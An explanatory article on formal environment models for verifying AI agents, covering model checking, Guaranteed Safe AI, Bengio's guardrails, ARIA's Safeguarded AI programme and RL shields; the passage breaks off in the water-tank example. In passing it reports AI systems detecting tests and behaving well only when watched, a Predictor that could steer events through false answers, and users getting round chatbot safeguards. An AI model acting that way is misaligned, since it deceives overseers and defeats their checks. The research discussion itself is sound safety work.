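# Formally specified environments for AI agents: what they let us test and guarantee

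## What it means to specify an agent's environment formally

A formally specified environment is a mathematical description of an agent's surroundings, precise enough that a computer can work out what may follow from each of the agent's actions. The agent may be a delivery robot, an aircraft controller or a language model that operates software. The description, called an *environment model* or sometimes a "world model", sets out the states the environment can be in and how it responds to what the agent does. Engineers write such models mainly for *formal verification*, which means proving that a property holds in every behaviour the model allows, whereas ordinary testing covers only the behaviours that someone tried.

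Verification began with circuits and programs, long before anyone applied it to AI agents. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis's *Turing Lecture* traces model checking, an automatic form of verification, to papers they wrote in 1981. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), work on probabilistic systems started in the same decade, at first because randomised algorithms were hard to prove correct by hand. Robots and other autonomous systems have since become a large part of the field. One project in the survey put mobile robots in offices and care homes, and the robots' control software repeated the analysis as its map of the building changed.

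Whether an agent is safe depends on its environment as well as its program. Someone with the full code of a robot's controller can prove that it outputs the command "slow" whenever its sensor reports an obstacle within a metre. But whether the robot then hits a person depends on the brakes, the floor and the person, none of which the code describes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes an environment model one of the three parts of its framework for AI safety. It argues that without such a model one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, while the properties people care about often relate inputs to outcomes. To prove that an agent's actions never lead to someone being harmed, one needs a description of which actions lead to harm in which circumstances.

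### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a corridor six cells long, beside an open stairwell. If it moves slowly, it advances one cell per step and has a 0.002 probability of falling into the stairwell at each step. If it moves fast, it advances two cells per step, and the probability of a fall rises to 0.02 per step. Its owners will accept at most a 0.02 probability of a fall per crossing.

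The robot and corridor interact in the standard way that *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes for learning agents. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state. A *state* records everything in the environment that affects what happens next. The corridor has eight states, one for each robot position from 0 at the near end to 6 at the far end, and one for having fallen. The *actions* are "slow" and "fast", with "fast" available only where two cells remain. A *transition* is a move from one state to the next, and an *observation* is what the agent learns about the current state, which may be only part of it. A *policy*, or strategy, is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions.

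### Kinds of environment model

The simplest kind of model is a *finite transition system*. Uribe's *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving* defines it as a set of states, a set of initial states and a relation that lists which states can follow each state. A run is a path through those states. In a transition system for the corridor, a slow step from position 2 leads either to position 3 or into the stairwell, and the model doesn't specify how likely each outcome is. The model is enough to determine whether a fall is possible. But a fall is possible at either speed, so an owner who wants to compare the speeds also needs probabilities.

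A *Markov decision process* (MDP) gives the probability of each outcome of an action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that assigns a probability distribution over next states to a state and an action. It also has labels, such as *hazard* and *goal*, which mark the states that a property will refer to. In the corridor, a robot at position 2 that takes the action "slow" moves to position 3 with probability 0.998 and to the hazard with probability 0.002. If it takes "fast", it moves to position 4 with probability 0.98 and to the hazard with probability 0.02. "Markov" means that these probabilities may depend only on the current state and action. If the robot's wheels lose their grip as they wear, then wear has to become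 part of the state, which multiplies the number of states from the original eight.

Fixing the policy leaves no choices open, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model in which each state has a single distribution over next states. One can then calculate the probability of a fall.

Robots seldom know their state exactly. A *partially observed MDP* (POMDP) adds a function from states to observations, and the policy may depend only on the observations and actions so far. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a goal and avoid a hazard on a grid of six locations, two of which look the same to it. The robot should turn south in one of these and continue east in the other. A policy without memory must do the same thing in both, and its probability of success is zero. A policy with memory can move the robot east twice before turning south, which makes it more likely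 that the robot turns in the right place. POMDPs are also harder to analyse than fully observed MDPs, since no algorithm can answer questions without a time limit for every POMDP.

All of these models advance in discrete steps, but a physical robot moves continuously. A *hybrid system* combines discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. While the corridor robot brakes, for example, its position *x* and speed *v* might obey *dx/dt = v* and *dv/dt = −b*, where *b* is the braking force per unit of mass. A decision to release the brakes switches the model to a different pair of equations. The braking equations imply that the robot needs a distance of *v²/2b* to stop. A model in which the robot jumps from cell to cell has no equivalent of this stopping distance. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) names self-driving vehicles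 and their controllers as systems that need hybrid models.

### Probability and nondeterminism

An environment model can leave an outcome open in two ways. It can assign a probability to each possibility, or it can list the possibilities without probabilities, which is called *nondeterminism*. A proof about a nondeterministic model has to hold for every possibility listed.

Suppose that the corridor floor is sometimes wet, and that a wet floor raises the risk of a fall on each slow step from 0.002 to 0.005. The probability of a fall in a slow crossing is then 0.012 on a dry floor and 0.030 on a wet one. If records show that the floor is wet on one day in ten, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 0.030, or about 0.014, and the robot meets its limit of 0.02. If the modeller writes only "the floor may be wet or dry", the proof has to cover the wet floor, and it fails because 0.030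 is over the limit. Both models are legitimate, and the choice between them depends on whether there is evidence for the one-in-ten figure and whether the owners care about the average day or each day.

Nondeterminism suits cases where the modeller has no sound basis for assigning probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for people, whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail. The modeller specifies a set of things a person might do, and the verifier checks the property against each. In computer security, nondeterminism represents an adversary, who will not choose attacks at random. Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) cite work that used an MDP in this way to find the best sequences of queries for extracting a bank customer's PIN through a programming interface. The agent's own options are also nondeterministic until someone fixes a policy. Interval MDPs fall between nondeterminism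 and exact probabilities. The modeller gives a range for each probability, say 0.001 to 0.003, and the proof must hold for every value in the range.

### Stating what must never happen

A *safety property* is a precise statement of what must never happen, or may happen only with a stated small probability. Alshiekh and colleagues give two examples: the water level in a tank never falls below one litre, and a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. In the strict sense they use, any run that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. An observer can therefore detect a violation from a finite part of the run.

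Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, reduces such a property to a line. "The robot never enters the hazard" becomes

G ¬hazard

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". The corridor's owners want something weaker, and they can write it in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL):

P≤0.02 [ F hazard ]

Here F means "at some step", and the whole line means that the probability of ever entering the hazard is at most 0.02.

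An agent can easily satisfy a property of this kind by doing nothing, since a robot that never moves never falls. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), five small open language models each steered a figure across a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. For four of them, the calculated probability of falling into a hole was between 0.96 and 0.98. For the fifth, a Mistral model, it was zero, but its policy reached only four squares, too few to get to the goal six moves from the start. The "until" operator, written U, rules out such policies. The property P≥0.98 [ ¬hazard U goal ] requires a probability of at least 0.98 that the robot reaches the goal without entering the hazard on the way.

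### Model checking

A *model checker* is a program that systematically explores a model's states to decide whether a given property holds. For the corridor, we can do the calculation by hand. A fast crossing takes three steps, each with a 0.02 probability of a fall, so the total probability of a fall is 1 − 0.98³ = 0.059. The fast policy fails because this is almost three times the limit. A slow crossing takes six steps, each with a 0.002 probability of a fall, so the total is 1 − 0.998⁶ = 0.012. The slow policy passes, even though the robot spends twice as many steps beside the stairwell.

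The robot could also mix its speeds. There are thirteen possible sequences of moves across the corridor, and a model checker covers them all. Even one fast move and four slow ones give 0.028, which is over the limit, so the robot must move slowly throughout to stay within it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2021) define "the MDP satisfies the property" to mean that the bound holds under every strategy. The corridor fails by that standard unless the model also fixes the robot's policy to the slow one.

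Trial runs could easily mislead the robot's owner. Twenty fast crossings would pass without a fall about 30 percent of the time, and the owner might then conclude that the fast robot was safe. The calculation avoids this sampling error because it includes every run the model allows, weighted by its probability.

When a property fails, a model checker can usually produce a *counterexample*, a run that the model allows and that violates the property. A single run is enough to refute G ¬hazard, such as one where the robot makes two fast moves and falls on the second. Refuting a bound on probability takes several runs together. In a fast crossing, a fall at the first step has probability 0.02, which only equals the limit. A fall at the second step adds 0.0196, which puts the total over the limit and refutes the claim. The engineer learns from these runs that the problem is the speed itself, not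 a rare combination of events.

The same procedure works when the agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Gross and colleagues describe each state to a language model in words, turn its reply into an action, and add to the Markov chain only the states that action can lead to. The model checker Storm then analyses the finished chain. Their method requires a policy that always chooses the same action in a given state, regardless of earlier states, and they used it on small environments.

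A later experiment shows most clearly how much full coverage matters. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote the weights of small neural networks directly, and the model checker Storm checked the resulting policies. One network drove a simulated taxi that had to complete two jobs and, until it had done so, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. As first written, the network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of states, yet it met the requirement with probability 1. Corrections against a list of optimal actions raised that share to 98.4 percent, but the probability of meeting the requirement dropped to 0. This is possible because errors matter only in states the taxi reaches, where even a few can make it fail. A score averaged over states doesn't show whether the errors are in those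 states. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model produced a network that met the requirement again.

### Theorem proving

Model checking explores a system's states, so in its basic form it needs a finite number of them. *Theorem proving* derives the property from a logical description of the system. In the notation of *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a theorem prover shows ⊢ ψ ⇒ φ, meaning that the description ψ implies the property φ, while a model checker shows M ⊨ φ, meaning that φ holds in the particular model M.

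Uribe sets out the basic rule for proving that a property always holds, which is to find an *invariant*, an assertion that holds at the start, that every transition preserves, and that implies the property. Suppose a corridor of any length has a pit at cell *h*, and a robot starts at cell 0, short of the pit, and advances from cell *x* only if *x* + 1 is less than *h*. The invariant is *x* < *h*. It holds at the start, the robot's rule preserves it at each move, and it implies that the robot is never at *h*. This proof covers corridors of every length, whereas a model checker would have to check each length separately.

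The hard part is finding the invariant, which can take considerable human skill for a realistic system. Shankar's *Machine-Assisted Verification Using Theorem Proving and Model Checking* describes theorem proving as completely general but in need of significant guidance, and model checking as largely automatic but limited to systems that are essentially finite. Uribe adds that a failed proof attempt normally produces no counterexample, so the user cannot tell whether the system is faulty or the proof needs a better idea.

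Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) describe a conjecture that McIver and Morgan made in 2005 about which starting configurations make a certain self-repairing network protocol slowest to recover. Model checking supported the conjecture, but checking finite cases could not prove it in general. Mathematicians took more than ten years to prove it.

### Sound abstraction

Engineers often replace a model that is too large to analyse with a simpler one. The simpler model is a *sound abstraction* if it allows every behaviour of the detailed model, and possibly others. A proof that no behaviour of the simpler model violates a safety property therefore holds for the detailed model too.

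In a real corridor, the risk of a slow step would vary from cell to cell with the lighting and floor slope. A modeller can avoid measuring every cell by showing that none exceeds 0.002 and allowing any risk up to that figure at each step of the simple model. The worst-case risk is still 0.012, so the slow robot is also safe in the detailed model, even though nobody has built that model. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a cautious abstraction like this can have finitely many states even when the full MDP has infinitely many or is only approximately known.

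A failure in the simple model, however, does not imply a failure in the detailed one. It may come from behaviour that the detailed model rules out, in which case the counterexample is spurious. Seshia and colleagues expect spurious counterexamples to be a serious obstacle for systems such as a car in rush-hour traffic. A model broad enough to include everything other drivers might do would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice.

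### Results that hold in a model

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the general form of a verification result as *E, M ⊨ P*, meaning that in environment *E*, system *M* satisfies property *P*. For the slow robot, the result is that in the eight-state MDP with a risk of 0.002 per slow step, the policy of always moving slowly satisfies P≤0.02 [ F hazard ]. If the MDP is left out, this becomes an unproven claim about a real corridor.

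Changing *E* can reverse the verdict even when the agent stays the same. Gross took six taxi policies that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them in a model with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The faults in those two were in states after the second job, which the first model didn't include, so no analysis of that model could have found them.

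Because the environment is written down, other people can repeat the checks. Gross notes that a language model may write a different network on each request, but that checking a finished network gives the same verdict every time. An engineer who changes the corridor robot's controller can replay the old counterexample to see whether the fault is gone. The engineer can also compare the new controller with a rival under identical conditions, which a physical corridor can't exactly reproduce.

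The assumptions are also written down, so people can dispute them. Wing notes that verification must assume both *E* and *P* are correct, though the modeller may need to revise either along the way. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) warns that in some settings it may be impossible to provide a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment. In the corridor example, a critic can at least check the model against a measured risk. The slow robot meets its limit as long as the risk per step stays below about 0.00336, so a measurement of 0.005 would refute the claim that the robot is safe there.

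Things the modeller never thought to include are harder to dispute. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) imagines a warehouse delivery agent that has trained mostly in the main corridor and comes to favour a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the agent has never seen the forklifts that use it. The eight-state corridor model has a similar gap, since it contains no people. A cleaner who reads the model can notice this and object before the robot first crosses the corridor.

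## The case for proving safety against a model of the world

Some researchers want guarantees like the corridor robot's for AI systems powerful enough to cause disasters. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, present the fullest case for this in their framework. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires an environment model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation never happens or an upper bound on its probability. Where neither is available, the framework accepts an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows.

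One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. An AI "bioengineering agent" would have to show, for each sequence, that the risk stays below a set bound. The environment model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, which covers a large part of biology.

Because the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, nobody has to understand the AI system itself. The system can be an opaque neural network, and it can even write the proofs. Finding a proof may require an enormous search, but a checker of a few hundred lines of human-written code can confirm one. People still have to trust the checker, the specification and the environment model.

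### Why testing falls short

AI developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour with evaluations and red teams, groups of people who try to provoke it. These methods find real faults, but a clean result does not rule out serious faults that the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

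Rare failures also take very long tests to rule out. The framework paper suggests that a car which drives a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of finishing the test without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 percent confidence takes about three million failure-free miles, and ruling out a rate of one failure per billion miles takes about three billion.

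Driving more test miles doesn't help if conditions later change, because the old record no longer applies. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them. An AI system could also detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present. According to *Yoshua Bengio* (Transformer, 2026), the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, warned in February 2026 that models increasingly detect when researchers are studying them.

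Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, and automated attacks that use a system's internal states are at level 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the state space remains uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate is now below 0.4 percent per decade, which they attribute to a deeper theory of civil engineering.

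They also expect social benefits. A regulator can challenge a written specification or a stated level of risk. Rival companies or states can check a proof certificate without trusting each other, much as parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's activities. A good specification and verification method can serve many AI systems, whereas evaluators have to repeat their tests for each new one.

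For failures that are rare and very harmful, the argument against relying on tests alone is convincing. It doesn't show that a proof would do better, because a proof that assumed patient drivers would also be unreliable around aggressive ones. But the proof includes a written assumption about other drivers, which software in the car can compare with what the sensors report. The framework recommends this kind of monitoring, along with a backup controller that can bring the car to a safe state.

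### Six levels of environment model

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank kinds of environment models by how much safety each would provide if someone succeeded in building it. The corridor robot can illustrate all six levels.

| Level | Source of the environment model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Engineers train a controller on recorded crossings and try it out |
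| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models they already trust | The generator proposes many explanations of falls, and engineers check that it gives enough weight to textbook friction |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts audit in full | A language model drafts a program that links speed, slope and water to falls, and engineers check all of it |
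| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A proof shows that the eight-state model allows every fall that the mechanics of wheels and floor allow |
| 5 | None; the property must hold in every possible world | A proof shows that the controller outputs "slow" whenever its sensor reports an obstacle |

Level 5 provides the most certainty, but few useful properties hold in every possible world. The proof about the controller holds on any floor because it covers only the controller's inputs and outputs, but the claim that the robot never falls is false if the floor gives way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one system can use different levels for different parts, such as level 5 for its sensors and a weaker level for its interactions with people.

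Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and the framework puts these models at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since hand-written traffic models aren't usually derived from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of the world economy, sensitive ecosystems or human users entirely by hand. One alternative is for language models to write probabilistic programs, which make random choices and so define a distribution over outcomes. People can read such programs, and how much they audit them determines whether the result reaches level 2, 3 or possibly 4. The main difficulty will probably be getting the programs to predict accurately.

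### Modelling people without predicting them

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Anyone who needed one for a safety proof would therefore first have to build the kind of system whose safety was in doubt.

Nondeterminism avoids this problem because it needs only a list of what people might do. Suppose the corridor robot travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops in half a second, after 0.25 metres. If the model lets a person walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, the person can cover another 0.75 metres in that time. A robot that always starts braking while the person is more than a metre away therefore can't hit anyone while it is moving. The proof doesn't depend on why people walk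 where they do, so it covers distracted people as well as careful ones. It doesn't cover a child who runs at 4 metres per second, because the robot would then need 2.25 metres to stop safely.

This works because a person can move only a limited distance in half a second. Nondeterminism is much less useful for an agent that talks to people. If the model allows a reader to respond to advice in any way, some of those responses are harmful, so no advice can be proved safe. To prove any advice safe, the modeller has to exclude some responses, which takes the psychological knowledge that the modeller hoped to do without. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a robust specification against harmful advice would require a very detailed environment model.

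### Is the world too complex to model?

One objection to the framework is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. In a chaotic system, for instance, small errors grow until forecasts fail. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. If engineers can limit the probability that the model is wrong at each step, they can use that limit to calculate the final bound.

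This is a good answer to the worry about chaos, because a proof doesn't have to forecast where a chaotic system will go if it can bound where the system might go, as with the walking person. It works less well for things the model leaves out. The forklifts in Delgrange's warehouse were missing from the agent's model, and widening the range around each probability would not have added them. The framework's definition requires the model to include every potential future effect relevant to the specification, but no proof inside the model can show that it does. Engineers still have to use judgement or testing to estimate the chance that something is missing.

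A bolder reply is that the feared AI systems would themselves show that the world can be modeled. In many of the scenarios that worry researchers most, an AI system reliably carries out complicated plans. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if AI systems can become that powerful, people can also create sufficiently accurate models of the world. This is partly plausible, since reliable plans do require some regularity in the world. But the AI system's knowledge may exist only in the weights of a neural network, in a form that nobody can audit. The paper's own doubts about interpretable models of people support this objection.

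Reliable success doesn't always require detailed prediction either. A chess grandmaster can reliably beat a novice without knowing the novice's moves in advance, because the grandmaster responds to each move as it comes. An observer would need to know chess about as well as the grandmaster to predict the result from the position alone. The reply also doesn't apply to accidents, in which an AI system does harm because it failed to foresee the effects of its actions.

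Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the real world, and an environment model only makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably no other method can either. This is a strong answer to anyone who claims equal certainty for another method. A developer who relies on tests assumes that deployment will resemble the tests, often without writing down in what respects. But many safety measures don't aim for certainty. Restricted access and staged release, for example, can reduce a risk that nobody can quantify. The reply is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are true.

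### Models derived from physics

One ambitious way to get assumptions that people can trust is to derive the model from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues attribute this proposal to a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework. Physics is unfinished, but there is good reason to think its best theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, is unresolved but appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. An engineer would prove that the environment model is a sound abstraction of these theories and add a requirement to the specification that the system never leave the domain where they hold.

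The computation would be immense, and the framework paper lists this as one of the main challenges. The paper suggests combining models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as a collection of molecules and a molecule as a collection of atoms. Tegmark and Omohundro apply a similar idea to hardware, combining simple "provably compliant" sensors, actuators and memory devices into larger systems whose proofs build on the proofs of the parts. The physical level matters because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose nearer-term products, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted location or for a limited time.

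All of these are devices with a known design, where physics is most useful. An engineer can use mechanics to work out how far the corridor robot will slide on a given floor, but not whether a cleaner has left a bucket there, because that depends on the current state of the corridor. Even a model derived from physics has to take such facts from sensors or treat them as nondeterministic.

### A probability distribution over theories

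Bengio proposes learning the environment model from data and considering many candidate models at once. Each candidate, or *theory*, assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory a *posterior* probability, proportional to its initial probability (the *prior*) multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the risk of an action when one of the theories is true but nobody knows which.

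Suppose the corridor has a new floor coating that may be slippery. Under one theory, the robot's risk of falling is 0.012 per slow crossing, and under the other it is 0.030. The owners consider the two equally likely. They hang a net in the stairwell and watch the robot make 40 slow crossings without a fall. The posterior probability of the safer theory rises to 0.68, leaving 0.32 for the other. The average risk, weighted by these posteriors, is 0.018, under the owners' limit of 0.02. If the owners rely on this average, they will let the robot run without the net, even though there is about a one-in-three chance that the risk is 0.030, well over the limit.

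Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which selects the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. The product is 0.008 for the safer theory and 0.010 for the slippery one, so the rule selects the slippery theory and blocks the robot. They prove that, with enough independent observations, the selected theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't give that number of observations. After 50 crossings without a fall, the rule would switch to the safer theory, even though there is a 22 percent chance of 50 such crossings in a row on a slippery floor.

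A stricter version holds at every moment and doesn't require independent observations. It keeps a set of plausible theories and uses the highest harm probability in the set:

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max P(harm under theory *i*), for *i* in the set

A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable theories. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ* if *α* is smaller than *δ* times the prior of the true theory. In the corridor, if *δ* is 0.05 and that prior is one half, *α* must be below 0.025. The theory that the floor is slippery then stays in the set until the owners have seen about 200 crossings without a fall, which has a probability of only 0.2 percent on a slippery floor.

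The wait is tolerable with two theories, but among billions the true theory's prior may be tiny, and *α* has to shrink with it. The set can then include many theories that predict disaster from harmless actions. The bound doesn't apply if the true theory isn't among the candidates.

The paper's experiment shows how this caution can reduce an agent's reward. An agent with 1,024 candidate reward rules chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. With *α* close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With *α* close to one, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to simple averaging. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing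 posteriors for realistic theories.

### Scientist AI

Bengio now pursues the idea at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. Its design, called Scientist AI, centres on a "Predictor", a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the current theory. The training data distinguish claims from facts. "A newspaper reported that the bridge is closed" enters the data as an observation, while "the bridge is closed" is a hypothesis that might explain the report. The aim is to train the network to estimate what is true rather than imitate what people write, as a language model would. A guardrail then uses the network to estimate how much an action would raise the odds of harm, and blocks the action if the increase is above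 a threshold.

The new paper deals mainly with the danger that training might produce a Predictor that steers events by giving false answers. To prevent this, the training process may not use any signal that depends on the consequences of releasing a prediction. The central result is an inequality:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialised Predictors were sorted into bands by their score on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. *C* is the factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because training never rewards harm. The guarantee is only as strong as these plausibility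 arguments.

The inequality gives a reason to trust that the Predictor isn't scheming, but it also leaves open how accurate the environment model is. It measures danger by the ideal posterior, and the paper leaves as a separate question whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. The paper doesn't cover misuse, the safety of agents that developers build around the Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm.

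According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They are meant to serve first as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to turn the framework into working technology since 2024. Dalrymple was the first director of its programme, which has £59m in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The economic aim of the 2024 founding thesis was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The political aim was to use that success to help build a consensus that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

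The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine-learning strand, ARIA offered one organisation a grant of £18m, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It cancelled the strand before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the skills the grant was meant to develop would soon appear in general-purpose models. Even before the cancellation, he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

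ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in which AI would help control physical processes. It had planned to deploy AI there through an interface with quantitative guarantees, as a much safer alternative to general-purpose chat. The plan relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis that ARIA now describes as falsified. This problem affects the whole approach, because a gatekeeper gives no protection against AI systems that people can use without it.

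In 2026 Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May and moves the £18m to the tooling strand. Ammann gives the same reason as Dalrymple, the unexpected speed of AI progress. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The main product will be an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to write environment models, specifications and proofs. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for models that mix discrete and continuous change, or probability and nondeterminism. She expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and part of the toolkit will help people audit those.

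The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's reasons were that AI is enabling more people to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that feedback comes faster in information technology than elsewhere. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for proposals, adds that in what it calls "pure cyber", an attacker can only send bits through wires, so the possible attacks are bounded and engineers can, in principle, describe them completely. Verified software is therefore a far easier target for proof than a household robot or an economy. Pure cyber excludes deception of staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

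ARIA's £20m call is for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model, the description of what attackers can do, may omit real attacks, so it will also pay an independent red team to attack each component. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and verification, one week of attacks and one week of review.

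ARIA planned to start the first of these projects on 1 September 2026. In mid-November, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still said that ARIA would announce the successful teams "in the coming months". Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 30 November as the date for decisions on the next batch of applications. The rest of the programme is further along. Of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list, 15 were still active in August. One of the earlier application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In the cybersecurity projects, the red team will report any attack that succeeded despite the proofs at the end of each cycle.

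## The case for restricting a learning agent to actions the model shows to be safe

ARIA's gatekeeper and LawZero's guardrail would judge a powerful AI system's actions against a model of large parts of the world. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on a more modest version of this idea since 2015. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. Without protection, a robot trained this way learns that a stairwell is dangerous by falling into it. A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions, both during training and afterwards. It is computed from a model of the environment and a safety property.

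As in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, nobody has to understand the agent. A shield's model can also leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, picks up divers and must surface before the oxygen runs out. Their agent was a deep neural network that saw only the pixels on the screen. The shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board. It made the submarine surface in time and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored as well as an unshielded one, even though the shield's model left out enemies and points. However, the shield read its three inputs directly from the game's simulator, which gives exact values that a real submarine's sensors would not.

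### How to compute a shield

A shield that intervenes only when an action is about to cause harm will often be too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the car has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield therefore has to keep the agent out of every harmful state and every state from which it can no longer avoid harm.

To find these states, they treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows. The agent wins if the safety property never fails. Real environments are seldom adversarial, but an agent that can win this game stays safe under any outcome the model allows, so a nondeterministic model is enough.

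The standard way to solve such a game has four steps:

1. Combine the environment model with the safety property, so that each state also records whatever the property depends on, such as how long a valve has been open.
2. Start with the set of all states in which the property has not yet failed.
3. Remove every state in which the environment can force the game out of the set, whatever the agent does.
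4. Repeat step 3 until no more states drop out.

Each round of removals can make further removals necessary, because an action that looked safe may lead to a state that was just removed. The process ends because there are finitely many states. The states that remain form the *winning region*. In each of them, at least one action keeps the agent inside the region whatever the environment does, and the shield allows all such actions and no others.

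### The water tank

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. The agent has to learn to run the valve so that the heater uses less energy, but energy use isn't part of the shield's model.

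In temporal logic, with X for "at the next step", → for "implies" and ∧ for "and", the safety property is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
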